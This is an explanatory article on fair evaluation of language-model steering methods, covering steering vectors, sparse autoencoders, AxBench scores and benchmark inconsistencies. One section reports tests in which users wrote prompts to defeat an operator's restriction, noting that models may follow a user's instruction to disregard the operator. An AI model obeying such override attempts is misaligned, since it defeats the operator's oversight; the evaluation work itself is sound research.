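# How to compare steering methods for language models fairly

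## What steering methods do and why their results are hard to compare

A steering method moves a language model's outputs toward or away from a chosen behaviour, such as a topic, a tone or a tendency to refuse requests. Most steering methods edit numbers inside the model while it generates text, without changing its trained weights. Researchers study them as a lighter, more adjustable alternative to retraining, and as a way to test whether they understand what those internal numbers represent. New methods appear often, usually with a table in which they outperform older ones. These results are hard to compare across papers because, as Im and Li (2025) point out in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, earlier papers often tested their methods on different tasks and datasets and under different protocols.

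### Tokens, layers and the edit

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats. The computation runs through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds an activation vector for each token in the text, typically a list of a few thousand numbers, which the next layer updates. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran their tests on two of Google's open Gemma-2 models, one with 2 billion parameters and 26 layers, the other with 9 billion parameters and 42 layers.

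The basic steering operation is one addition:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the activation at one layer for one token. The steering vector v has the same dimension as h and points in a direction that should correspond to the target, which is the concept or behaviour to be increased or reduced. The steering strength α sets how far h moves along v, and a negative α moves it in the opposite direction. The model continues from h' instead of h, so the edit affects every later layer and every later token.

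The coefficient α means little without the length of the vector it multiplies. For example, take h = (2, 1, −1) and v = (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has length 1. With α = 5, h + αv = (5, 1, 3). A researcher who stores the same direction as (3, 0, 4) gets the same result with α = 1. Papers also differ in where they add the vector. Some add it at every token, and others only at the tokens after the user's prompt.

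### A model that talks about the Golden Gate Bridge

The best-known demonstration comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024). The researchers found a direction in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet that became active when a text or image concerned the Golden Gate Bridge. When they clamped the direction's value (held it fixed) at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. Clamping is the same addition, but α varies by token to make up the difference between the current value and the fixed one.

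Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) describes a version of Claude that the public could use for 24 hours. When asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longs to cross the bridge on a foggy day. In a post also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, Willison asked it for pet pelican names, and its first suggestion was "Golden Gate", because of the bird's "striking orange color and beautiful suspension cables".

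This demonstration used one striking target on a closed model, which outsiders cannot edit. Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, later tried to reproduce it with open-source models. A test needs a more exact task, such as getting the model to mention the Golden Gate Bridge when it answers questions unrelated to the bridge. Suppose the question is how to get a coffee stain out of a cotton shirt. These invented answers show the main possible outcomes.

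| Answer | Mentions the bridge | Answers the question | Readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Rinse it from the back with cold water, work in dish soap and wait ten minutes, about the time it takes to walk out to the first tower of the Golden Gate Bridge." | yes | yes | yes |
| "Rinse it from the back with cold water, work in dish soap and wait ten minutes." | no | yes | yes |
| "The Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937, and its towers are a wonderful sight in the fog." | yes | no | yes |
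| "Golden Gate the bridge, of fog and the the bridge Gate bridge and" | yes | no | no |

Steering succeeded only in the first answer. In the second, it failed but did no harm. The last two answers show damage, yet a program that counts answers containing "Golden Gate" would count both as successes. Other damage, such as worse arithmetic, does not show in an answer about laundry, so it needs separate tests.

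### Where the edit comes from

The simplest methods subtract average activations. For DiffMean, a researcher collects some texts that mention the bridge and some that do not, records the model's activations on both, and sets v to the mean of the first set minus the mean of the second. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) introduced contrastive activation addition (CAA), which averages the differences in activations over matched pairs of texts. Both texts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other ends with the other letter. The researcher records the activations at that final letter. Both methods use the same arithmetic, because the mean of the differences equals the difference of the means. They differ in the text they use and the tokens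 at which activations are recorded.

Other methods use the same kind of labelled activations but compute v differently, for instance as the direction of greatest variation or as the weights of a linear classifier. Im and Li prove that adding the mean difference brings the negative activations closer to their positive partners, in average squared distance, than adding any other fixed vector. This does not guarantee the best text, because the text also depends on how later layers process the edited activations.

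Learned vectors are trained directly on the text the model should produce. Training a supervised steering vector (SSV) adjusts v until the edited model gives high probability to example answers that mention the bridge. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a shared benchmark for steering methods, introduces ReFT-r1, which trains a single vector both to detect the target and to produce it. LoReFT learns a low-rank edit, which changes the activation only within a small subspace and by an amount that depends on the activation itself. Wu and colleagues classify LoReFT as fine-tuning, while Yang and colleagues classify it as steering, so a claim like "fine-tuning beats steering" can depend on how one method is classified.

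Sample outputs from Wu and colleagues show that the same nominal strength can have very different effects in different methods. The question was about natural selection, and the steering target was positive sentiment and enjoyable experiences. With ReFT-r1 at a strength of 0.2, the model explained natural selection but did not express the target. At 1.0 it did some of both, and at 1.2 it wrote about picnics and laughter instead of evolution. With SSV, also at 0.2, the model produced gibberish.

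A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that supplies directions without labelled examples. Its encoder turns each activation into a long list of feature values, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions, one per feature. Any of these directions, such as the Golden Gate Bridge direction, can serve as v. The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. Nobody picks the features in advance, so someone has to find one that matches the target, and a misleading feature label leads to a useless vector.

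A hypernetwork is a network that generates part of another network, in this case the vector v. *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) trained one on up to about 16,000 written descriptions of targets, each with example questions and answers. Given a new description, such as "references to the Golden Gate Bridge", the hypernetwork outputs a vector without further training. The best version also uses the model's activations on the current question, so v changes from one question to the next.

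Two other families of methods, prompting and fine-tuning, don't edit activations and serve as baselines. Prompting adds an instruction before the question to mention the bridge whatever the subject. The instruction can be a fixed sentence or written by another language model, as in Wu and colleagues' tests. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights by training on answers that mention the bridge. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights, while low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains small matrices to add to them. Neither baseline normally has a strength setting that can be increased afterwards.

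### Two true gains and no ranking

Two hypothetical papers each introduce a new method for the bridge task. Paper A tests a 9-billion-parameter model on travel questions and counts any answer that contains "Golden Gate" as a success. DiffMean scores 40% and method A scores 70%. Paper B tests a 2-billion-parameter model on questions about laundry and tax forms. It counts an answer as a success only if it mentions the bridge, addresses the question and reads well. DiffMean scores 10% and method B scores 30%.

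Both papers are honest and both gains are real. Method A gained more points, 30 against 20. Method B gained more in proportion, since it tripled the baseline and method A did not even double it. Neither fact says which method is better, because the two numbers that would settle it are missing:

| | Paper A's test | Paper B's test |
|---|---|---|
| DiffMean | 40% | 10% |
| Method A | 70% | unknown |
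| Method B | unknown | 30% |

Method B would be better on both tests if it scored 80% on paper A's test and method A scored 20% on paper B's. If those scores were 55% and 45% instead, method A would be better on both. The published scores are the same in either case, so they can't show which method is better. The shared baseline, DiffMean, doesn't help much either, because one paper may have searched carefully for its best strength while the other left it at a default.

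Two studies that compared prompting with activation methods got different results. Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviours in Llama 2 13B Chat and measured the probability the model gave to the answer letter that matched each behaviour. For corrigibility, roughly a willingness to accept correction, the probability was 0.79 with a system prompt asking for the behaviour, 0.83 with the steering vector alone, and 0.93 with both. The vector alone did better than the prompt alone on four of the seven behaviours, and adding it to the prompt improved the result on five. Wu and colleagues had Gemma-2 models write free text about hundreds of topics and found that prompting did better than every activation method they tried.

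These results are compatible because shifting the probability of the letter "A" differs from writing a paragraph that brings in a topic and still answers the question. The models, targets and prompts also differed. A reader deciding whether to steer or prompt on the bridge task should probably give more weight to the free-text result, because the bridge task also involves writing free text.

### What has to be equal

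A comparison can rank methods only if the method is the one thing that changes. Seven other things have to stay put.

- The target, down to its wording. Mentioning the bridge and claiming to be the bridge are different targets, and a vector that is good for one may be poor for the other.
- The model, including its size and whether its developer trained it to follow instructions. On the 0-to-2 scale that Wu and colleagues use, prompting rose from about 0.7 on the smaller Gemma model to about 1.1 on the larger, while LoRA slipped slightly. The gap between two methods on one model can therefore be a poor guide to the gap on another.
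- The inputs. Travel questions invite a mention of the bridge and laundry questions do not. Multiple-choice and open questions also have to stay apart.
- The data behind each method. Wu and colleagues gave their supervised methods up to 144 labelled examples per target. A hypernetwork has seen thousands of other targets before it meets the bridge, which may be a fair advantage in practice but belongs in the description of the result.
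- The tuning effort. A method that gets fourteen strengths to choose from will usually look better than the same method with one. Identical settings are not the answer, as the gibberish from SSV shows. What needs to match is the search each method gets.
- The decoding, meaning the rule that picks each token from the model's probabilities. Some papers add a penalty for repeated tokens, which can hide the repetition that heavy steering tends to cause. Wu and colleagues left it out, on the grounds that ordinary users do not normally apply one.
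- The scoring. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate open answers from 1 to 10 for the behaviour alone. Wu and colleagues had a smaller model rate the concept, relevance to the question and fluency, and combined the three so that a zero on any of them makes the whole score zero. The fluent answer about the bridge's towers, which ignores the stain, could do very well under one rule and get nothing under the other.

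Im and Li ran a controlled comparison of four ways of computing v on Llama 2 7B Chat, using the same contrastive pairs, layer and place in the network. They chose each method's strength from the same six values on a validation set, then reported scores on separate test questions. On corrigibility, the mean difference reached 90% accuracy, the linear classifier 82% and the first principal component of the differences 68%. These figures can be used to rank the methods, but only for multiple-choice questions on that model at that layer.

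## Defining the task and the use case

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, define steering as a task in which the model gets an instruction and a target, and its answer should follow the instruction and also bring in the target. The definition doesn't specify a mechanism, so it can be used to compare prompts with activation edits. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, use the same set-up with the Golden Gate Bridge as their example.

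That is enough to score an answer, but not to decide which methods to compare. A travel company might want its chatbot to mention the bridge, while a bank might want its chatbot never to discuss a certain topic. They have different options, and the best method for one may be useless to the other.

### What to write down

A full definition of the task has seven entries. The first is the target, worded precisely enough that two people would agree on whether an answer meets it. Wu, Yu and colleagues use both loose targets, such as terms related to apple trees, and strict ones, such as including a telephone number. The second is the direction of change, which is whether the method should induce the target, suppress it, or scale it up and down on demand. The third is the set of input questions, including their subject, language and format.

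The use case also depends on who writes the prompt and whether they cooperate. The operator, who runs the model, can write a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation). The user writes the rest of the prompt and may want the opposite of what the operator wants.

The methods an operator can run depend on their access to the model. Someone who rents a closed model can usually change only the input text, though some vendors also sell fine-tuning.

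The task definition also lists what steering must not change. Yang and colleagues sort possible damage into language quality, task capabilities, and safety and reliability. They note that AxBench tests for damage only in instruction following and fluency.

The last entry is the number of targets. Bao and colleagues point out that choosing a strength for one steering vector takes hundreds of sampled answers. That is tolerable for one target, but AxBench has 500, which would require 100,000 answers or more. With that many targets, a slightly weaker method that skips the search for a strength could be the better choice.

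With these entries in place, a rival is admissible if the operator could actually use it for the same job under the same conditions.

### Adding a topic or style for a cooperative user

Here the user wants the bridge in the answers, or at least doesn't mind it. The operator can ask for it in the prompt, so the comparison has to include prompting. This user has no reason to care how the bridge got there, although some researchers consider it unfair to compare steering with prompting. Fine-tuning can also be included if the operator has the weights and some example answers.

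The extra memory and computation that prompting needs are a poor reason to leave it out of a comparison. In Stanford NLP's *On representation steering* (2025), Zhengxuan Wu advises researchers to always start with a prompting baseline, and argues that a short steering prompt adds very little to both when the whole context is many thousands of tokens long.

Wu, Yu and colleagues tested this use case on AxBench's 0-to-2 scale. Their method, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), trains on pairs of answers to the same question, one with the target and one without. Adding the vector should make the answer with the target more likely than the one without it, and removing the vector's direction from the activations should do the reverse.

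On Gemma-2 9B, prompting scored about 1.07 and the RePS vector scored 0.89 at the better of two layers. On the 2-billion-parameter model, the RePS vector scored higher than prompting on one set of targets (0.76 versus 0.70) and lower on the other (0.61 versus 0.73). A LoRA trained with the same objective scored about 0.80 on both sets.

*Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025) reports a similar pattern for summaries of news articles. Steering vectors gave stronger control than prompts on smaller models and about the same control on larger ones. So for a cooperative user, an activation method probably has its best chance of beating prompts on a small model.

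### Suppressing a behaviour when users may be hostile

To test suppression, Wu, Yu and colleagues reversed the concept score, replacing s with 2 − s so that an answer without the target concept earns full marks. They combined it with the instruction-following and fluency scores as before, and rewrote the test questions to elicit the concept. The prompting baseline was a system prompt, written by another model, that told the model to avoid the concept. The activation method used the same RePS vector with a negative strength.

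Prompting scored highest on all four models. On Gemma-2 9B it reached about 1.4, against 1.10 for the vector at its better layer.

The ranking changed when users wrote prompts meant to defeat the restriction. This test used 20 rule-based targets, which a program could check. For the system prompt, the table shows the better result from placing it before or after the user's message.

| Job | Model | Prompt | RePS vector |
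|---|---|---|---|
| Add the target | Gemma-3 12B | 1.49 | 1.23 |
| | Gemma-3 27B | 1.55 | 1.27 |
| Suppress it, ordinary users | Gemma-3 12B | 1.30 | 1.04 |
| | Gemma-3 27B | 1.26 | 1.03 |
| Suppress it, hostile users | Gemma-3 12B | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| | Gemma-3 27B | 0.28 | 0.73 |

Scores can be compared only within a row, because the hostile test used different targets and checked them differently. Even so, the prompt clearly led in the other test and scored less than half as high as the vector in the hostile one. Wu, Yu and colleagues suggest that larger models follow instructions better, including a user's instruction to disregard the operator's.

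In another kind of hostile test on the 12B model, the vector did only about as well as a system prompt placed after the user's message, though much better than one placed before it. A fair comparison therefore includes more than one prompt placement. Making a model more robust can also make it less useful for ordinary requests. Bao and colleagues found that a vector that edits only a few prompt tokens balanced robustness and usefulness better than one that edits every token.

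Prompting is still a fair baseline here, since many operators would try it first, but it has to be tested on the same hostile prompts as every other method. A score from polite users alone isn't enough. Fine-tuning also belongs in the comparison, as does a filter that blocks finished answers, if the operator can accept a refusal in place of an answer. If users can download the model, they can delete the steering vector, so no run-time edit would work.

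### Turning a behaviour up and down

*From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the preferences people put in prompts into four types: choices among options (such as an output format), counts (such as three paragraphs), features that are present or absent (such as a title), and continuous qualities (such as formality). Only the continuous type really needs a continuously adjustable control. Such a control would suit "dwell on the bridge", which a response can do to varying degrees, but is unnecessary for "mention the bridge", which a response either does or doesn't do.

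Yang and colleagues observe that prompting has no explicit mechanism for adjusting strength continuously. This is a handicap, but prompting is still an option because an operator can write the intensity into the prompt as a number, for instance on a scale from 0 to 10. Zhang and colleagues compared this kind of prompt with their own method, which changes next-token probabilities during generation and needs no training. They report that their method gives stronger and better-calibrated control. It does not edit activations, so a paper about an adjustable steering vector has competing methods to consider beyond those that do.

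LoRA also qualifies, because a multiplier on its added matrices works as a strength setting, and Wu, Yu and colleagues train it that way. A single fixed sentence has only one strength, so it can't be included in the comparison.

The metric has to fit the use case. A method with the highest peak score may still be bad for adjusting a behaviour gradually if it has no effect up to a strength of 0.8 and makes the text unusable at 1.2. A better test for this purpose is to run the same questions at several strengths and measure whether the behaviour increases at each step, how even the increases are, and how much of the range still gives usable answers.

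### Finding out what a direction causes

Some researchers steer a model to learn what a direction in its activations does. For this purpose, the useful comparisons are with random directions of the same size and with directions that represent simpler explanations. A prompt that produces the same behaviour can help show how large an effect is, but it isn't a competing method here because it gives no information about what the direction does. A weak effect can count as a success if it is specific.

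Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, asked whether one direction changes both what a model says about its appetite for risk and what it does. They built directions with nine extraction methods, in four families:

- instructions to take or avoid risk in a particular game (two methods)
- the model's own choices in the game, bold against cautious, with no written description of risk (two methods)
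- descriptions of a risk-taking person, with no mention of the game (three methods)
- broad personality profiles that never mention risk (two methods)

They added these directions to four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, OLMo 3 and Ministral 3). Two games measured behaviour. In one, the model decides how many cards to flip, and in the other, how far to pump up a balloon. Each step increases both the reward and the risk of loss. Two questionnaires measured self-report, one about general personality and the other about willingness to take risks. The games and questionnaires were run in separate sessions with the same direction, layers and strength.

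The researchers added each direction first with a positive sign and then with a negative sign, and called the difference between the two results its swing. They used eight random directions per model as the null control. They counted an effect if its swing differed from the mean random swing by more than 3.5 standard deviations of the random swings, in the intended direction. The table gives median swings in units of that standard deviation.

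| Source of the direction | Games | Questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the game | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |
| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taker | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

The directions from the descriptions and profiles together passed the threshold in 31 of 40 questionnaire tests and in none of the 40 game tests. The directions from the model's own choices passed in all 16 game tests. A paper that scored these directions by questionnaire would rank the personality profiles well above the model's own choices, and a paper that used the games would report the opposite, even though both could call the target "risk-taking".

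Directions derived from game instructions seemed to affect both the games and the questionnaires, passing in 11 of 16 game tests and 24 of 32 questionnaire tests. But one of those instructions was to flip as many cards as possible, so the direction might partly represent "choose a large number". When the researchers removed twelve directions for such surface features, the instruction directions kept only 32% of their effect on the games, compared with 74% for the own-choice directions, and the remaining effect did not pass the threshold at any strength tested.

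Even for those, "risk-taking" is too broad a name, because a direction from one game kept only 7% of its effect in the other. The evidence better supports a name like "flips more cards in this game." The study covers one trait and single decisions, and it measures results from answer-token probabilities, so it doesn't show how the same directions would affect long written answers or agents acting over many steps.

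### How exact the target is

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents SteerEval, a benchmark that sets the same kind of target at three levels of detail. For enthusiasm, the broad level requires only an enthusiastic answer, the middle level requires celebratory emphasis, and the strictest level requires the word "hooray". The benchmark covers three domains (personality, sentiment and language features), with eight targets at each level in each domain, or 72 in all. Each target has 70 training, 5 validation and 30 test examples.

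An LLM judge scored the target, instruction following and fluency from 0 to 4, and the harmonic mean, which stays low if any one of them is low, gave the overall score. For the activation methods, Xu and colleagues chose the strength on the validation examples. These are the overall scores for personality targets on Gemma-2 9B:

| Method | What to express | How to express it | Exact words |
|---|---|---|---|
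| No steering | 0.58 | 1.01 | 0.06 |
| Prompt without examples | 2.99 | 3.21 | 3.17 |
| DiffMean | 3.10 | 3.10 | 0.05 |
| RePS vector | 3.04 | 3.48 | 2.12 |

The three methods are nearly tied at the broad level. When the answer has to contain particular words, DiffMean does no better than an unsteered model, while the prompt does as well as it did at the broad level. A plausible reason is that a vector pushes every token the same way, which suits a general tendency better than a phrase that should appear once.

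The ranking also depends on the domain. RePS beat the prompt at the middle level for personality, but for sentiment it trailed by 2.53 to 3.39. These results cover only single questions with one target each, and Xu and colleagues do not claim that their tuning was optimal for every target, especially at the two finer levels.

The bridge task could be defined broadly or strictly. "The answer refers to the bridge" is fairly broad, and "the answer contains the words Golden Gate Bridge" is as strict as the "hooray" example.

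### Which language

*CLaS-Bench* (Gurgurov, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether steering can control the language of a model's answer. It uses 70 open questions translated into 31 other languages, and native speakers corrected the translations. Each of the 32 languages serves as the target for questions in all 32, which gives 2,240 tests per target language. A classifier identifies the language of each answer, and an LLM judge rates its relevance. The final score is the harmonic mean of the language and relevance scores, on a scale of 0 to 100.

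On Llama 3.1 8B, DiffMean averaged 84.5 and a one-line English instruction, such as "Respond in German", averaged 67.7. On Aya Expanse 8B, a model built for many languages, the instruction averaged 90.2 and DiffMean 83.1. The gaps were wider for some individual languages. On Llama, DiffMean scored higher for German (95.4 to 70.6), but the instruction scored higher for Swahili (83.8 to 49.8) and Georgian (80.3 to 32.9). An average over only European languages would have hidden most of DiffMean's failures.

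Only 3.7% of Llama's answers were in English when it was prompted to answer in English, which seems oddly low. One in 32 questions (3.1%) was already in English, so the instruction had almost no effect. This may reflect the one-line prompt more than prompting in general, particularly as Gurgurov and colleagues searched for a good layer and strength for DiffMean but report no similar search for the prompt.

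### The bridge task, filled in

The running example is the cooperative use case, with a broad target and English questions.

| Entry | Bridge task |
|---|---|
| Target | The answer refers to the Golden Gate Bridge at least once, by name or by a description that fits no other bridge. The model does not have to claim to be the bridge. |
| Direction | Induce. One good setting is enough, and the method does not have to work as a dial. |
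| Inputs | Single questions in English that have nothing to do with bridges, San Francisco or travel, such as how to get coffee out of a cotton shirt. The answer is free text. |
| Prompt writer | An ordinary user asks the question and does not resist the mention. The operator may add text before the question. |
| Access | The operator runs an open instruction-trained model and can change its prompt, activations and weights. |
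| Must not change | The answer still deals with the question and reads well. Separate tests of arithmetic, factual knowledge and refusal of harmful requests stay close to the unsteered model's results. |
| Number of targets | One, which supports a claim about the bridge. A claim that one method beats another in general needs the same test on many targets. |
| Admissible rivals | A prompt that asks for the bridge, LoRA, full fine-tuning and any activation method, with a random direction as the null control. |

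## Running every method in the same code: the AxBench benchmark

Once the task is settled, every admissible method has to run in the same harness, which is shared code that holds the model, data, decoding and scoring constant while the researcher swaps methods. Each method supplies only the part that edits the prompt, the weights or the activations. For the bridge task, the prompt, the LoRA and every steering vector are then tested with the same laundry questions, length limit and judge.

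Researchers who write their own code for each paper make many small choices that readers may never see. Some of these can change a score as much as a new method does.

### Settings that change the score

The clearest measured case is the choice between adding an SAE feature and clamping it. Suppose the bridge feature has a value of 2 on one token and 15 on the next, and the researcher sets the strength to 10. Addition raises the values to about 12 and 25. Clamping sets both to 10, which weakens the feature on the second token. Wu and colleagues tested both methods with the same SAEs, targets and judge. Addition averaged 0.165 on their 0-to-2 scale, and clamping averaged 0.088. A clamping variant that only raises values, and so would leave the 15 unchanged, averaged 0.090. Two papers could therefore both report scores for "SAE steering" that differ by a factor of nearly two for this reason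 alone.

The code also determines which tokens a method edits. A vector added at every token acts again each time the model generates a token, while an edit limited to the prompt affects later tokens only through attention. In tests by Wu, Yu and colleagues, LoReFT edited only the first five and last five tokens of the prompt. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, clamped SAE features on every token, including the beginning-of-sequence token.

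Instruction-trained models are trained on text in a chat template, a set of markers showing where the user's message ends and the answer begins. Without it, a model may continue the question instead of answering it. If a vector is built from plain text and applied to templated text, it also acts on activations unlike those it was built from. Wu and colleagues put their training examples into the model's own template.

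The length of a vector multiplies the steering strength, so Wu and colleagues rescale directions such as DiffMean to length 1, then multiply them by the largest activation observed for that target. A strength of 1 is therefore roughly as strong as the concept gets in natural text. For SAEs they took the maximum from Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues SAE features, and for other methods they measured it on their own data. When they used their own data for SAEs too, the average changed only from 0.165 to 0.152, so the source of the maximum mattered much less than clamping.

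Decoding and output length affect the text that the judge scores. Wu and colleagues sampled at temperature 1.0, drawing each token from the model's unmodified probabilities, and noticed that the decoding rule could raise or lower a method's score. They also stopped each answer at 128 tokens, so one of their sample answers breaks off at "It's a beautiful". A short limit hides repetition that starts late and any mention of the bridge that would come in the last paragraph.

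### How AxBench works, step by step

Wu and colleagues built AxBench because no shared test covered prompting, fine-tuning and activation methods together. It tests both steering and concept detection, which is recognizing whether a text contains the target concept.

1. The targets come from the labels of SAE features in GemmaScope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma-2. Language models wrote most of the labels. The benchmark covers layers 10 and 20 of the 2-billion-parameter model and layers 20 and 31 of the 9-billion-parameter model, with a separate list of 500 targets for each of these four combinations.
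2. For each target, GPT-4o-mini writes 72 answers that bring it in. Another 72 answers, without the target, come from the model that will later be steered. These make up the 144 training examples.
3. Each method builds its edit from these examples, or from as many of them as it needs. SAEs need none, and the prompting baseline needs only the target's description.
4. The harness draws 10 instructions for each target from AlpacaEval, a public set of test instructions that played no part in training.
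5. The model answers each instruction at 14 strengths, in up to 128 tokens. GPT-4o-mini then rates the target, relevance and fluency, and the harness combines the ratings into a score from 0 to 2.
6. Five of the instructions serve to choose the best strength for that target. The reported score comes from the other five, at that strength.

One activation method at one layer therefore produces 500 × 10 × 14 = 70,000 answers. Only 2,500 of them count towards the final score, five for each target. Prompting and fine-tuning have no strength setting here, so Wu and colleagues scored them on the five test instructions.

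The targets are more varied than the bridge example suggests, and include "References to rental services and associated equipment" and "Layout attributes in a UI design context". Between 63% and 72% of the targets in each list concern ordinary text, and the rest concern code or mathematics. Xu and colleagues object that such targets are often very fine-grained and aren't organized by subject or level of detail, and that the test instructions are a random sample, not designed to test particular targets. An average over 500 such targets is good evidence about methods in general, but may be a poor guide to any one use case.

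A less obvious weakness of the training data is that the answers with and without the target respond to different instructions and come from different models. For a code-related target, the positive examples are about code, while 70% of the negative examples are ordinary text. A method that compares the two sets can pick up these differences along with the target. GPT-4o-mini was also told to include the target even if the result was not fully coherent, so a method that learns to imitate those answers may pick up some of their awkwardness.

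### What the scores show

These are the averages over the four combinations of model and layer:

| Method | What it changes | Steering score (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | the input text | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | activations at four layers | 0.741 |
| LoRA | weights at four layers | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | activations at one layer | 0.543 |
| DiffMean | activations at one layer | 0.239 |
| SAE | activations at one layer | 0.165 |

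An answer with no zero among its three ratings scores at least 1. An average of 0.165 therefore means that at most about one SAE answer in six scored above zero, and for DiffMean at most about one in four did. The low averages come mostly from answers that scored zero, not from many mediocre ones.

Wu and colleagues also compared other methods against SAEs, one target at a time. In the preprint's table, ReFT-r1 won 81.8% of these comparisons and DiffMean won 58.7%. The text gives 88.0% and 61.6%, so it helps to state which set a quoted win rate comes from.

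As the middle column of the table shows, LoReFT and LoRA act at four layers, while the three methods below them act at one. Part of LoReFT's lead over ReFT-r1 could come from the extra layers, and this test can't separate their effect from that of the rest of the method.

The choice of layer also has a large effect. On the larger model, ReFT-r1 fell from 0.630 at layer 20 to 0.401 at layer 31, and DiffMean fell from 0.322 to 0.158. The layer is probably the main reason, because the two lists of targets were about equally hard for prompting, which uses no layer (it scored 1.075 on the layer-20 targets and 1.072 on the layer-31 targets).

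Prompting is no longer the best method on every part of AxBench. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, trained an activation edit to imitate the changes a steering prompt causes inside the model. Their best version, which acts at all layers and adjusts its strength from token to token, beat prompting on the layer-20 targets for both models. It did so by expressing the target more strongly, but on the smaller model the answers became noticeably less relevant to the question.

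### ReFT-r1, and why detection did not predict steering

ReFT-r1 uses its single vector w for both detection and steering. To detect the target, it computes a score for each token:

a = max(0, h · w)

Here h · w is the dot product, which is large when the activation h points along w. During training, the method averages the k highest token scores in the text and adds that multiple of w to every token:

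h' = h + (mean of the k highest scores) × w

If k is 2 and the token scores are 0, 3, 0, 5 and 1, the two highest scores average 4, so every activation moves by 4w. Training adjusts w so that the edited model assigns high probability to the example answers that contain the target. A penalty on the token scores keeps most of them near zero, which makes w a more selective detector. At test time, a chosen strength replaces the average.

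Wu and colleagues measured detection by the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen text with the target scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The test included difficult negatives, which are texts without the target that use a related word in another sense. For the bridge, such a text might discuss a dental bridge.

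| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| DiffMean | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |

DiffMean matched ReFT-r1 at detecting targets but scored less than half as high on steering. At layer 31 of the larger model, DiffMean detected targets better (0.921 to 0.869), but ReFT-r1 still scored more than twice as high on steering.

For example, suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first makes the model talk about the bridge, and the second reflects an incidental difference between the two sets of training texts and does nothing useful to the output. The texts with the bridge average (1, 3) and the others average (0, 0), so DiffMean points along (1, 3). This direction detects the bridge well because both numbers are higher when the bridge is present. But steering with it raises the second number by 3 for every 1 it adds to the first, and a change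 that large may damage the text. ReFT-r1 can avoid some of this unneeded change because its training scores a vector by the text that results from adding it, which DiffMean doesn't take into account.

The same gap affected how Wu and colleagues tuned their methods. To save computation, they used detection scores to choose training settings, such as the learning rate, for every method that can detect, including those they also used for steering. The supervised steering vector (SSV) then scored between 0.001 and 0.072 on steering.

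Wu, Yu and colleagues later trained single vectors with the same basic objective, and these scored between 0.568 and 0.788 on the same four lists of targets. This time they tuned on the steering score, with 72 training runs for each combination of method and objective. They also varied the steering strength at random during training, which made the results more stable. The AxBench score for SSV therefore seems to be a poor measure of how well a learned vector can steer. The shared code standardized the test, but SSV was still badly tuned for it.

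### Different tests under one name

Many later papers report scores "on AxBench", but they often keep only part of the original test. The changes fall in several places.

- **Targets.** Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the SAE labels with tags from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, such as "baseball". SAE scores rose, but so did prompting scores, and they suggest that the model may simply have understood the plainer labels better. They report SAE results close to LoRA's, but the LoRA score comes from the original AxBench, where LoRA had to express the original labels.
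- **Task.** *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) uses the AxBench scoring for the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which sorts learning goals from remembering to creating. Its method scored 1.399 at the "evaluate" level. That is higher than any score in the original table, but it belongs to a different task.
- **Training data.** Wu, Yu and colleagues added the missing answers to make 72 matched pairs per target, which RePS needs. Yang and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, write 72 new pairs.
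- **Model and length.** For the larger Gemma-3 models, Wu, Yu and colleagues used 100 targets and allowed 768 tokens instead of 128. Prompting scored higher there than on Gemma-2 9B, but the newer model is only one of several possible reasons.
- **Judge.** Jørgensen and Hansen name GPT-4o as their judge in one place and GPT-4o-mini in another. A reader can't tell from this whether their judge matches the original.
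- **What is new at test time.** In AxBench, a method trains on the target and meets new instructions. Sun and colleagues also test their hypernetwork on targets it has never seen, which is harder.

The rule for choosing the strength changes as well:

| Test | Layers | How it sets the strength |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues (AxBench) | 10 and 20 (2B), 20 and 31 (9B) | per target, on 5 of 10 instructions |
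| Yang and colleagues | 20 (2B and 9B) | one per method, on the instructions used for scoring |
| Jørgensen and Hansen | 17 and 32 (9B) | per feature, by repeated splits of 20 instructions |

Jørgensen and Hansen wrongly describe AxBench as using a single strength for all features, when it chose one for each target. They still included a useful control, rerunning prompting and SAE steering on 100 randomly chosen features with the original labels, and got results largely consistent with the published ones. A difference in the code is therefore a less likely explanation for their higher SAE scores than the new labels and the way they selected features. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, kept the AxBench targets and nearly tripled the SAE score by selecting features differently.

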